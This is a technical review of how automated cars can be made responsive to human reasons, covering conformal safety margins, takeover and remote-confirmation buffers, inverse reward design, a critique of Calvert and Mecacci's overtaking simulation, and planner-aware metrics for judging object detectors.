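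Reasons are not numbers, so b can't be added to them directly. Designers can use the equation if they replace a reason with a measurable quantity, such as metres of clearance or seconds of warning, or if they treat b as an extra step before the car acts.

### A margin on the gap

Suppose people want the car to stay at least 1.5 metres from a cyclist. The car acts on its own estimate of the gap, which is sometimes too large. If it aims for exactly 1.5 metres and overestimates by 0.2, the actual gap is only 1.3 metres. Adding a margin of b metres, so that the car aims for an estimated gap of 1.5 + b, covers overestimates of up to b.

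Engineers can calculate b with split conformal prediction, a statistical method explained step by step in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021). They record 99 passes, measure the true gap each time with an accurate instrument, and subtract it from the car's estimate. They sort the 99 differences from smallest to largest, counting underestimates as negative, and take the 95th as b. If b is 0.3 metres, the car aims for 1.8 metres.

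When the next pass adds a hundredth error to the list, that error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, provided all the passes come from the same conditions. It exceeds b only if it is one of the five largest, so the cyclist gets at least 1.5 metres with a probability of at least 95 per cent. In general, for n recordings and a tolerated failure rate α, b is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The result holds however the errors are distributed and however bad the car's estimates are, although bad estimates lead to a large b.

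But 95 per cent still allows one pass in 20 to be too close, and the guarantee does not limit how close. To reduce that to one in 10,000, engineers need at least 9,999 recordings. With fewer, the margin becomes infinite and the car never overtakes. The algorithm in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024), which applies the method to following another car, includes the infinite margin explicitly.

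The 95 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 99 passes the engineers might have recorded. The true rate varies from set to set, following a Beta(95, 5) distribution, and nine times out of ten it lies between about 91 and 98 per cent. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 recordings sufficient for most purposes.

The 95 per cent guarantee is also an average over situations. If one pass in 20 happens at dusk, the car could leave enough room on every daytime pass and too little on every pass at dusk, and the guarantee would still hold. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for dusk if they have enough recordings of it, but no method can guarantee 95 per cent in every situation without further assumptions. A partial remedy is to give more weight to recordings that resemble the present scene, as *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous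 Driving* (2026) does for a monitor that raises an alarm in unsafe scenes.

The assumption that all passes come from the same conditions fails when the car moves to a new city or gets a new camera. It can also fail because of how the planner selects paths. If the planner compares 20 possible paths and ranks highest those with the largest estimated gaps, it will tend to choose paths whose gaps it has overestimated. The recordings therefore have to come from passes that the planner selected.

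A margin of this kind covers errors in measurement or in following a planned path. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) handles path-following errors in a similar way. But Equation 1 is about a difference in reasons, and 1.5 metres is a guess about what cyclists want. Researchers could use the same method to improve that guess by asking 99 cyclists for the narrowest gap at which they feel safe and taking the 95th smallest answer. That gap would satisfy a new cyclist from the same population with a probability of at least 95 per cent. A car that used both margins would give a cyclist the gap they want at least 90 per cent of the time, since each margin can fail in at most 5 per cent of cases. This only works for reasons that people can express as a quantity, such as distance.

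### Time to hand over control

Calvert and colleagues cite takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 56 metres in 2 seconds and 722 metres in 26.

The figures come from *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), a study in which 26 people drove a simulator with the automation switched on. The drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper, and took over when the car signaled them to. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

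The two researchers want designers to allow for this whole range, not just the average driver. Even the slowest of the 26 drivers does not set a safe upper limit, because by the same argument about ranks, a 27th driver from the same population has a one-in-27 chance of being slower than all of them.

Nothing urgent was happening in these trials, so 26 seconds does not show how quickly a driver can act in an emergency. It is a reasonable buffer for events the car can foresee, such as a motorway exit or the end of the stretch where it can drive itself. Eriksson warns that much shorter notice, such as the 7 seconds found in some studies of urgent takeovers, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly unnecessarily.

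A buffer of this length is impossible for sudden hazards. Uber's car in Tempe first detected the pedestrian from about 107 metres away, a distance that a car at 100 km/h covers in less than 4 seconds. Some drivers would not take over in that time, so the car needs a response of its own, such as braking, that does not depend on the handover.

A time buffer also starts only when the car alerts the driver, and a car that has overlooked a hazard will not do so. The Delft simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* tested this case. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the collision. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In the other, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed against its steering, then handed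 over full control.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports that drivers reacted faster and stayed further from a collision when they shared the steering. Keeping drivers involved may therefore be an alternative to warning them earlier, because it may reduce the time they need to respond. However, one participant felt less responsible when the shared steering forced certain moves. The study also used deliberately simple versions of both control modes it compared, without the audible requests that a real car might give, so the size of the difference may not be the same on the road.

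### Asking for confirmation

A driverless taxi cannot hand control to a driver, but it can request confirmation from a person before it acts on a decision. Designers set the size of this buffer by choosing the confidence level the car must reach to act without confirmation.

San Francisco's power failure on 20 December 2025 showed that such requests can hold up traffic. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check first. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo said the outage had caused a spike in requests and a backlog that delayed some responses. A commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stuck cars were blocking one another,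 so staff may have had to free them in a particular order.

In a hypothetical example, ten assistants who each need 20 seconds per request can answer 30 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. If a blackout raises the rate to 40, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits 10 minutes. A staff that is more than large enough on an ordinary day is too small when a single cause makes every car request help at once.

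Waymo responded by shrinking the buffer. In *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), it announced an update that gives its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross such intersections "more decisively".

Confirmation also helps only if the person's answer is better than the car's own judgement. In Austin, a Waymo car that had correctly stopped for a school bus drove on after a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. Suppose assistants fail to recognise a school bus in 20 of 1,000 such requests. Cars that always obey them will pass 20 buses illegally. If the cars move only when their own classifier also finds no school bus, and the classifier misses one bus in ten, independently of the assistants, the number falls to 2. But cars will then sometimes stay behind an ordinary bus until someone resolves the disagreement. Bad light or an unusual paint scheme could also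 mislead both the assistant and the classifier, which would make the second check less useful.

Calvert and colleagues suggest asking the driver or occupant. The passenger who is late for a meeting can easily say whether to overtake the cyclist across the double line, but the answer reflects the passenger's reasons, not those of the cyclist or the lawmaker.

### Doubt about the objective itself

The buffers described so far leave the car's objective unchanged. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed having the car treat its objective as uncertain. In their method, the reward that designers wrote is only evidence of the reward they intended, and it is good evidence only for situations like those they had in mind.

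The method starts with a set of candidate rewards, any of which the designers might have intended, and a prior probability for each. It then estimates how likely the designers would have been to write the actual reward if they had intended a particular candidate:

P(written | intended) ∝ exp(β·V)

To find V, the method works out how the car would behave in the training situations under the written reward, then scores that behaviour with the intended reward. A higher β represents more competent designers. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the prior probabilities to give an updated probability for each candidate.

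In the cyclist example, the written reward gave 140 points for passing and 100 for waiting, so the car passed. The designers may have intended this, or they may have wanted a further penalty of 60 points for frightening the cyclist, which would reduce the score for passing to 80. Suppose that the two candidates are equally likely at first, that β is 0.1, and that the designers could have written just two rewards, one that makes the car pass and one that makes it wait. Designers who intended no penalty would write the first with a probability of e¹⁴/(e¹⁴ + e¹⁰), or 98 per cent. Designers who intended the penalty would do so with a probability of e⁸/(e⁸ + e¹⁰), or 12 per cent. Since they did write it, the candidate without the penalty is now about 89 per cent likely. Because the designers had cyclists in mind, leaving out the penalty is evidence that they didn't intend one.

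Suppose the car meets a horse and rider instead of the cyclist, and the training situations contained no horses. A reward with a 60-point penalty for passing a horse would have produced the same behaviour in training as one without it, so the written reward is no evidence either way and both candidates stay at 50 per cent. Passing the horse scores 140 without the penalty and 80 with it, an average of 110. Waiting scores 100, so a planner that maximises the average still passes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the planner choose the action with the best worst case. The worst case for passing is 80, so the car stays behind the horse.

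They tested the method on a robot in a simulated grid world. Its designer had planned for dirt, grass and a target, but had forgotten lava, which appeared in the test maps. The cautious planner entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also avoided lava when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both planners did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal planner did worse because the classifier could label lava as a target, and the cautious planner because the behaviour it reasoned from had been planned on the classifier's labels rather than the raw measurements, which made its inference harder. Automated cars also often put a detector ahead of the planner. If the detector labels the horse a cyclist and passes on only that label,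 the planner has no basis for uncertainty about what the object is.

The idea has appeared in work on driving mainly as an illustration and in simplified simulations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) mentions a self-driving car whose designers had only clear weather in mind. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) used the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane, with a reward of six weighted terms. Their program uses doubt about the intended reward during development, rather than to make the car cautious on the road. It searches for the traffic scene in which the designer's answer would reveal most about the intended reward. The designer then revises the reward to suit that scene.

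He and Dragan tried this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The resulting rewards led to fewer collisions and other violations in new scenes than rewards the experts had designed on random scenes or the most crowded ones. The designers learned less from crowded scenes, probably because earlier versions of the reward already handled them. In the experiments with simulated designers, the car crashed in one informative scene on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. The program also found near misses that broke none of the seven rules the researchers used for scoring, so a search for rule violations would have overlooked them. The other vehicles in the simulation drove at constant speed, and the researchers assumed the car perceived everything correctly.

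More recent driving research often deals with uncertainty about what will happen rather than about what people want. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), several networks predict how well a manoeuvre will turn out, and the framework adjusts the car's safety constraints according to how much their predictions differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) is closer to the difference in Equation 1 because it reduces the reward wherever human annotators disagree, but it is not about driving.

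### Missing reasons and the costs of caution

A margin can only add caution about something the car already takes into account. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes one incident in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. An officer's raised hand is a reason to stay stopped even when the traffic light is green. If the software gives that signal no weight, a wider gap or a longer warning time will not help, and a request for confirmation will help only if the car notices that something is unusual. Inverse reward design has the same limit, because the candidate rewards cannot differ over police signals if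 none of them includes those signals.

On a narrow road, there may also be no safe direction in which to add b, even though the plus sign in Equation 1 implies that there is one. For example, if the lanes are 3.25 metres wide and a cyclist's outer elbow is 1 metre from the edge of the road, a car 1.9 metres wide that passes with a gap of 1.5 metres extends 1.15 metres into the oncoming lane. That leaves 2.1 metres, just enough for another car of the same width. Adding a margin of 0.3 metres to the gap leaves only 1.8 metres, so the other car no longer fits. The margin that protects the cyclist from errors in the estimated gap therefore increases the danger to oncoming traffic, unless the passing car waits until the oncoming lane is clear for the whole manoeuvre.

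Margins also add up when each team sets one for its own component. If the detector's engineers add 0.3 metres, the prediction team 0.5 and the planning team another 0.3, the car keeps an extra 1.1 metres and may never find room to pass. Independent errors rarely all reach their limits together. If they follow bell curves centred on zero, a total margin of about 0.66 metres gives the level of protection each team wanted for its own component. Engineers can avoid the excess by calculating one margin from the error in the final gap.

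Some of the harm from a hesitant car falls on other people. Calvert and colleagues note that other vehicles regularly rear-ended Google's early self-driving cars when these were stopped or barely moving. They attribute this partly to human drivers not anticipating what the cars would do. Uber's one-second braking delay was another buffer that could harm people outside the car.

A planner that prepares for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that would avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designers further questions will be essential. Their planner also needs a reference point, because rewards only have meaning relative to one another. When the robot is very unsure, it stays where it is if the reference is its starting position, and falls back on its typical behaviour in training if that is the reference.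 Using typical behaviour as the reference worked best in the grid world. Staying put is a sensible default behind a horse on a country road but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway.

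## A simulated car that maximises human reasons while overtaking a cyclist

Calvert and Mecacci (2020) tried to put human reasons into the quantity a car maximises. Their paper, *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, which shares an author with the 2023 chapter, expressed meaningful human control as a number and used parts of it to decide when a simulated car should overtake a cyclist. The street is narrow, with two-way traffic and limited but sufficient room to pass. The car makes every decision itself.

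The simulated car's program is a short set of formulas, plus a few numbers that change after each encounter with a cyclist. It contains no neural network. This counts as integration under the 2023 proposal, because safety and a short journey are separate terms in what the car maximises.

### The control score and the overtaking rule

Calvert and Mecacci build the control score from the two conditions of tracking and tracing:

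control = tracking + tracing

tracking = safety + travel time

tracing = knowledge × capacity

The four basic scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so control can reach about 3. The safety score represents people's intention not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe. It rises with the car's distance from the cyclist and from the centre line, and falls with its speed. The travel time score represents the driver's wish to finish the journey quickly, and drops while the car waits. It combines the time needed to pass, weighted 0.8, with closeness to the car's preferred speed, weighted 0.2.

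Knowledge starts at 0.4 and approaches 1 as the car meets more cyclists. Capacity depends on how earlier passes went. With the published settings, it equals the share that did not go wrong, so it is 0.9 if one pass in ten went wrong.

The car does not maximise the whole sum. During an encounter it looks for the gap and speed that maximise tracking, while knowledge and capacity change only between encounters. A separate rule determines when it pulls out:

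2 × knowledge × capacity × safety > travel time

If knowledge is 0.7, capacity 0.9 and safety 0.5, the left side is 2 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.63. With a travel-time score of 0.9, the car stays behind the cyclist, and it overtakes once the score falls below 0.63. Calvert and Mecacci explain that the 2 balances the quantities and has no physical meaning. Without it, the car would wait until the score fell below 0.315.

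### Two hundred encounters

The simulated car met the cyclist 200 times. Each encounter ran in steps of 0.1 seconds and lasted up to 60 seconds. The cyclist rode at 4 metres per second, and the car's preferred speed was 12 metres per second, or about 43 km/h. The lane had 1.2 metres of free space after subtracting the widths of an average car and a cyclist.

The cyclist weaved by up to 0.6 metres to either side, plus a random shift of up to 0.2 metres, and the car could not predict these movements. Once the car started to overtake, it finished without checking again. It had to gain 12 metres on the cyclist, which took 1.5 seconds at the simulated speeds. If the sideways gap between them shrank to zero in that time, the program recorded a bad pass. On a real road, the two would collide unless the car took evasive action.

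The car made fewer bad passes as it gained experience, and the control score rose. It also got past the cyclist sooner. The paper's discussion mentions an increase in travel time, but this probably refers to the travel-time score. The car's speed stayed at 12 metres per second, so in practice it adjusted only the gap.

Calvert and Mecacci write in the abstract that the case shows the validity of the approach, but in the body of the paper they more modestly call it an "arbitrary demonstration" with arbitrary parameter values. They also warn against reading much into the absolute numbers. They think the score is most useful for comparisons, such as checking whether control has increased since an earlier moment.

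That comparison is a problem here, because part of the increase is built in. The formula for knowledge is

knowledge = 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 1/kʰ)

where k is the number of encounters so far and h sets how fast knowledge grows. The paper gives no value for h. If it were 1, knowledge would be 0.7 at the second encounter and 0.94 at the tenth, however the car drove. With capacity fixed at 0.9, tracing would climb from 0.36 to almost 0.9 even if the car made exactly the same pass 200 times. Calvert and Mecacci report that safety, travel time and tracing all improved, so the built-in growth is not the whole explanation, but their results do not separate it from the rest.

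A baseline would have helped, but they decided against one because some ethical risks are impossible to quantify, which they thought made comparison with a benchmark invalid. Bad passes and waiting times are easy to count, though. They could have run the same car with its experience frozen, or a car that always keeps a fixed gap, and repeated each series with different random movements by the cyclist.

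### What the car learns from experience

The overtaking rule also determines how much safety the car requires before it pulls out. The table gives the lowest sufficient safety score at three levels of knowledge, with capacity at 0.9 throughout. The last column gives the limit for a car at its preferred speed, because the travel-time score cannot fall below 0.2 at that speed.

| Knowledge | Travel-time score 0.9 (just arrived) | Travel-time score 0.63 | Travel-time score 0.2 (long wait) |
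|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Does not overtake | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Waiting greatly lowers the required safety score, although it makes the cyclist no safer. A car with knowledge of 0.7 needs a score of 0.71 when it has just caught up with the cyclist, but only 0.16 after a long wait.

Experience also lowers the requirement, although it doesn't make the simulated car better at handling a narrow gap, as it might a human driver. The car makes its hundredth pass exactly as it made its first, without checking the gap while it is alongside the cyclist. Those 1.5 seconds are long enough to check the gap 15 times and brake or move over, but the program gives the car no way to do so, and its behaviour therefore fails to track the facts when they matter most.

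By contrast, a bad pass makes the car more cautious. It reduces capacity, which makes the car more patient, and it adds one centimetre to the gap the car aims for in future. The added gap is a buffer of the kind the 2023 chapter later proposed, but the car builds it through near-collisions, or collisions if nobody intervenes, and needs 30 bad passes to add 30 centimetres. Engineers using the conformal method can instead calculate a margin from 99 measured passes in which the car hits nobody.

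The car also learns nothing from a pass that only frightens the cyclist. The program counts a pass as good unless the gap reaches zero, so a pass with 5 centimetres to spare would count as a success. The safety score is supposed to cover feelings of unsafety, but the feedback after each pass leaves them out. Learning this way is acceptable in a simulator, but even there a near miss should count against the car.

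### The printed safety formula

With the published settings, the safety score is

safety = [log(g₁/v) + log(g₂/v)] / 5

where g₁ is the gap to the cyclist in metres, g₂ the gap to the centre line and v the car's speed in metres per second. The program replaces negative results with 0 and results above 1 with 1.

These settings do not work on the simulated street. At 12 metres per second, a gap of less than 1.2 metres gives a ratio below 0.1, and the logarithm of any number below 1 is negative. Two gaps of 0.6 metres, for example, give −1.2 with natural logarithms, which the program turns into 0. The left side of the overtaking rule is then 0, while the travel-time score is at least 0.2, so the car would follow the cyclist for the full 60 seconds in every encounter. To reach the safety score of 0.5 in the example above, the car would need about 42 metres of room on each side.

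The published results describe a car that does overtake, so the simulation must have used a different formula or different settings. The program may have measured the gaps in centimetres, in which case two gaps of 60 would give a plausible score of 0.64. There is a similar slip earlier in the paper, where the overtaking rule is missing the 2. With these discrepancies and no value for h, other researchers cannot reproduce the simulation from the paper alone.

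A corrected formula would fix the arithmetic, but it would leave open whether people's reasons should be added up in this way.

### Adding up reasons

In a sum, a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another. A car with perfect tracking and no tracing gets a control score of 2, while one that does reasonably well on both, with 1.1 for tracking and 0.8 for tracing, gets only 1.9. But both conditions must be satisfied, as Santoni de Sio and colleagues, including Calvert and Mecacci, wrote two years later.

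In their 2020 paper, Calvert and Mecacci multiply knowledge by capacity because they consider either one irrelevant without the other. The same is true of tracking and tracing, so it would be better to multiply those too, which would give the car with no tracing a score of 0 and the other car 0.88. Calvert and Mecacci instead add them with equal weights, and acknowledge that this is arbitrary and that they have no evidence for or against it.

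The same problem arises within tracking, where it affects how the car drives. A pass with a safety score of 0.2 and a travel-time score of 1.0 totals 1.2. A safer, slower pass with scores of 0.7 and 0.4 totals 1.1, so the car makes the more dangerous pass. Doubling the weight of safety changes the totals to 1.4 and 1.8, and the car makes the safer pass instead. An arbitrary weight can therefore determine how close the car comes to the cyclist.

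*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) turns the answers of the 18 experts who watched the video of the cyclist into an order of priority, in which values such as saving time count only when they do not compromise safety. No choice of weight in a weighted sum would fully match this order, because a large enough gain in time always outweighs a small enough loss of safety. A minimum safety score would come closer, and *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses minimum scores for each person involved.

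Ranking the reasons from distal to proximal would not help either, because the order depends entirely on how they are classified. Calvert and Mecacci class the driver's wish for a short journey as a strategic reason and safety as a tactical one, which makes the wish more distal. Under the simple policy that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had sketched a year earlier, a more distal reason takes precedence, so the driver's hurry would come before the cyclist's safety. If safety is classed as a moral value instead, as it is in most of this literature, the order is reversed.

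Sometimes there may be no correct order. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) argues that reasons do not always favour a single course of action, even after someone has weighed them. Adding up the weighted reasons hides such cases because one option almost always gets a higher total. The simulated car treats a total of 1.2 against 1.1 as a clear preference, although the difference comes from weights that nobody can justify.

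### The car's experience and human knowledge

Tracing requires a person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it. The 2020 formula instead assigns a knowledge value to the "vehicle/driver" and increases it whenever the car meets a cyclist. In a car that makes all its own decisions, this value increases even if nobody is paying attention.

Counting would be a poor measure even of a human's readiness. Uber's operator in Tempe was looking at a phone before the crash, although she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. With h set to 1, the formula would give her a knowledge score of 0.99.

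The formula also omits responsibility. Calvert and Mecacci assume that the driver or the designers are aware of their role, so the calculation leaves out half of the tracing condition. Capacity is based only on the record of past passes. In driving-simulator experiments, Suryana found that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking, but tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. To measure tracing, researchers therefore have to ask people what they understand and what they feel responsible for.

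The same dissertation, which Calvert co-supervised, describes existing formal models of human reasons, such as the 2020 one, as hypothetical and dependent on strong structural assumptions. It adds that nobody had built the 2020 proposal into the control software that automated vehicles normally use. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues object that the earlier variables had no empirical link to real driving, and they base their own thresholds on studies of cyclists and drivers.

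In a 2025 review of the field, Calvert credits the 2020 paper mainly for its taxonomies, two diagrams that break tracking down into the people involved and their reasons, and tracing into knowledge, capacity and moral awareness. The taxonomies cover far more than the simulation does. Calvert and Mecacci left laws, norms and moral standards out of the formulas because of their "immense complexity", so the simulated car keeps its distance from the centre line for safety but not for legal reasons.

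## Object detectors judged and trained by what their errors do to driving

Calvert and Mecacci's simulated car needed no detector, because the program supplied the gap to the cyclist. A real car has to find the cyclist with its sensors, and its detector will make mistakes. Some of these mistakes matter far more to people than others, but the usual ways of scoring and training detectors largely ignore this difference. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to change this by working out how each mistake affects the driving.

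### Two missed cars

Standard accuracy scores count it as equally bad when a detector misses a distant parked car that covers only a few pixels of the camera image and when it misses a car braking hard just in front. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) use this example in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* to explain what is wrong with these scores.

The most common score for object detectors is average precision. A detector gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1, and engineers discard the boxes below a threshold. A remaining box matches an object if it overlaps the box a human drew around that object enough, or if the two centres are close enough. Precision is the share of remaining boxes that match an object, and recall is the share of objects that have a matching box. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, and average precision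 summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. In a test with 10,000 labelled cars, every missed car lowers recall by 0.01 percentage points, wherever it is and whatever it is doing.

A more elaborate score comes with nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Half of the nuScenes Detection Score is average precision, and the other half reflects errors in the position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes of the detected objects. Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles at a time from these scenes, choosing them by distance or speed. The score stayed roughly the same whichever vehicles they deleted.

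### Comparing two plans

Their alternative, planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how much a detector's mistakes would change a car's plan. This requires a planner, so they first trained a neural network to forecast where a vehicle will go, using 1.2 million recorded trajectories from nuScenes. The network receives a map and the boxes from the past two seconds. For each time step in the next four seconds, it assigns a probability to every 30-centimetre square around the car.

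To score a detector, they run the network twice on the same scene, once with the human-drawn boxes and once with the detector's boxes. They then add up the differences between the two forecasts:

PKL = Σₜ D(pₜ ‖ qₜ), with D(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x)·ln[p(x)/q(x)]

Here pₜ is the forecast for moment t with the true objects, qₜ is the forecast with the detected ones, and x runs over the squares. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher scores are worse.

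Suppose the grid has only two squares, one where the automated car ends up if it slows down and one where it ends up if it carries on. With the braking car in view, the network might give slowing down a probability of 0.9. Without the braking car, that probability might drop to 0.1. D is then 0.9·ln 9 + 0.1·ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Removing the distant parked car barely changes either probability, so D is close to zero.

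PKL also measures the effect of detecting objects that do not exist. MEGVII, a leading detector at the time, scored worst when it detected a nonexistent object directly in front of the car, which made the truck ahead appear to be reversing. It scored best in a scene where the car was waiting at a light and several falsely detected pedestrians did not change the plan. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that people on the pavement matter to an automated taxi, which has to find its passengers.

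They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare two versions of a scene with different artificial errors and pick the more dangerous one. In 730 responses on 75 scenes, the workers agreed with PKL 79 per cent of the time. The test used only pairs on which PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed, so this figure does not measure how often people agree with PKL in general. Some workers also misunderstood the task and described a detection error as an actual collision in their comments. The workers were asked only about danger, so the results do not cover lawful, comfortable or considerate driving.

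Human reasons influence PKL indirectly. The network imitates recorded drivers, so an object counts to the extent that it tended to change what drivers did. This is correlation in the sense of the 2023 proposal, and it covers only reasons that the network's input can reveal. The published input has three map layers (pedestrian crossings, walkways and car parks) and five snapshots of the boxes as plain outlines. It contains no traffic lights, destination or object labels. PKL would therefore not penalise a detector for labelling a pedestrian as a traffic cone, provided it drew the box correctly. Such an error could be fatal in Tempe, where Uber's software predicted paths from labels.

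### A changed plan is not always a worse one

Later researchers have mostly used PKL as a baseline to improve on. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that the size of a change in the plan is a poor measure of its harm. A phantom traffic cone may send the car on a wide detour with mild consequences, while an error that shifts the path only slightly may make the car hit a real cone. If an obstacle can be passed equally well on the left or the right, an error that switches sides changes the plan a great deal but does no harm.

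Li and Yang therefore measure the change in the planner's preferences. Their planner gives each possible action a utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes. Let a* be the best action given the true objects, and a any other action. The effect of a detection error on the choice between them is:

Δ(a) = [U(a*) − U(a)] with the detected objects − [U(a*) − U(a)] with the true objects

The final score is the lowest value of Δ over all the actions the planner considered. In one of their examples, a cone stands to the left of the car's path. Driving on has a utility of 0, and braking hard has −5. The detector places the cone in the car's path, which lowers the utility of driving on to −10. The preference for driving on falls from 5 to −5, so Δ is −10.

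In a simulated test, a car travelling at 14 metres per second failed to detect a stationary obstacle ahead. PKL rated the miss as worse the closer the obstacle was. For a car whose planner limits braking to 4 m/s² for comfort, Li and Yang's measure instead rated a miss at 30 metres as the worst, because the car could just have stopped in time if it had detected the obstacle. At 20 or 25 metres, it would have hit the obstacle even if it had detected it. The comfort limit on braking therefore helped determine which miss the measure rated worst.

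This is closer to integration than PKL is. The detector's score reflects the planner's goals, which include safety, obeying traffic rules, smoothness and progress, so anything missing from those goals is also missing from the score. For example, detecting the obstacle at 20 metres would still let the comfortable car slow to about 9 metres per second before the impact. If the utility gave no credit for a gentler collision, this detection would score almost nothing, and the designers would be repeating Uber's decision not to brake hard merely to soften a crash.

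Li and Yang also asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of scenes that contained real detection errors and that the measures ranked differently. The drivers preferred the utility-based ranking to PKL's by 61 to 39 per cent, and to the nuScenes score's by 82 to 18 per cent. This is moderate support from a small group. In one recorded scene, a phantom object would have made the car brake with a jerk of 76 m/s³, when the usual limit is about 1 m/s³, but PKL indicated only a mild change.

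Both measures depend on the planner. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, had already pointed out that a flaw in the planner might cause a poor PKL score. They proposed learning a cost function from recorded human driving, with terms such as progress, gentle control and collision avoidance. They then calculated how much the cost changed when each object's position changed slightly, and gave more weight in an ordinary accuracy score to errors about the objects that affected the cost most. In a simulated head-on encounter, they compared two equally inaccurate forecasts of the other vehicle's movement. The forecast that veered into the car's path received a 25 per cent higher penalty.

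Such a cost function is easier to check for missing reasons than a neural planner. Li and Yang reply that a response to small changes may not show the effect of a large error, such as missing an object.

### Which scores predict good driving?

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) found that, surprisingly, a measure that only compares boxes predicted driving better than one that takes the planner into account. They tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The test was closed-loop, meaning that each decision affects what the car encounters next. They then calculated the correlation between each detection score and the driving results, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

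| Detection score | Correlation with overall driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Distance between the end points of the two plans | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The overall driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The planner-based measures in the table are simple distances between planned paths. Schreier and colleagues tested neither PKL nor the utility-based measure, and used only one planner. Sixteen detectors are also too few to separate the scores reliably. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.784 runs from about 0.47 to 0.92, which includes the figures for both ordinary scores. The study does not refute planner-based measures,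 but it leaves their proponents to show that they track driving more closely than average precision does. Schreier and colleagues note that none of the earlier proposals had come with such evidence.

Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the overall driving score. The paper explains that such weights favour defensive cars, which complete less of their route. Anyone who weights a detector's errors by distance is therefore also choosing how much progress along the route to give up for safety.

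Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, found a similar conflict when they applied weights while the detector was running. They calculated each object's criticality from its distance, whether its path would cross the car's, and the time left before a collision. On ten nuScenes scenes, discarding detections with low criticality improved one detector's average PKL from 79 to 44. Keeping every highly critical detection, however doubtful, gave a PKL of 81 at best, because many of the objects did not exist. Yet in one scene, keeping these detections restored a real bus that the detector had found with too little confidence, and the planned path became visibly safer. Ceccarelli and Montecchi caution that PKL measures distance from a reference plan, not safety.

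Some recent scores include a judgement about danger without using a planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) counts an object as missed if the detector places its nearest surface more than 0.5 metres too far away. An object placed too close by the same amount still counts as detected, because underestimating the distance usually makes the car stop early. The 0.5 metres represents the margin that the planner already keeps.

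Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a related rule in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*. A good box should cover the whole object as seen from the car and be no farther away than the object. In their earlier closed-loop simulations, a score that combined this rule with the nuScenes score correlated at 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for the nuScenes score alone and 0.699 for average precision. Adding a simple geometric rule can thus improve how well a score predicts collisions, the only outcome these correlations cover.

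### A loss that favours the near side

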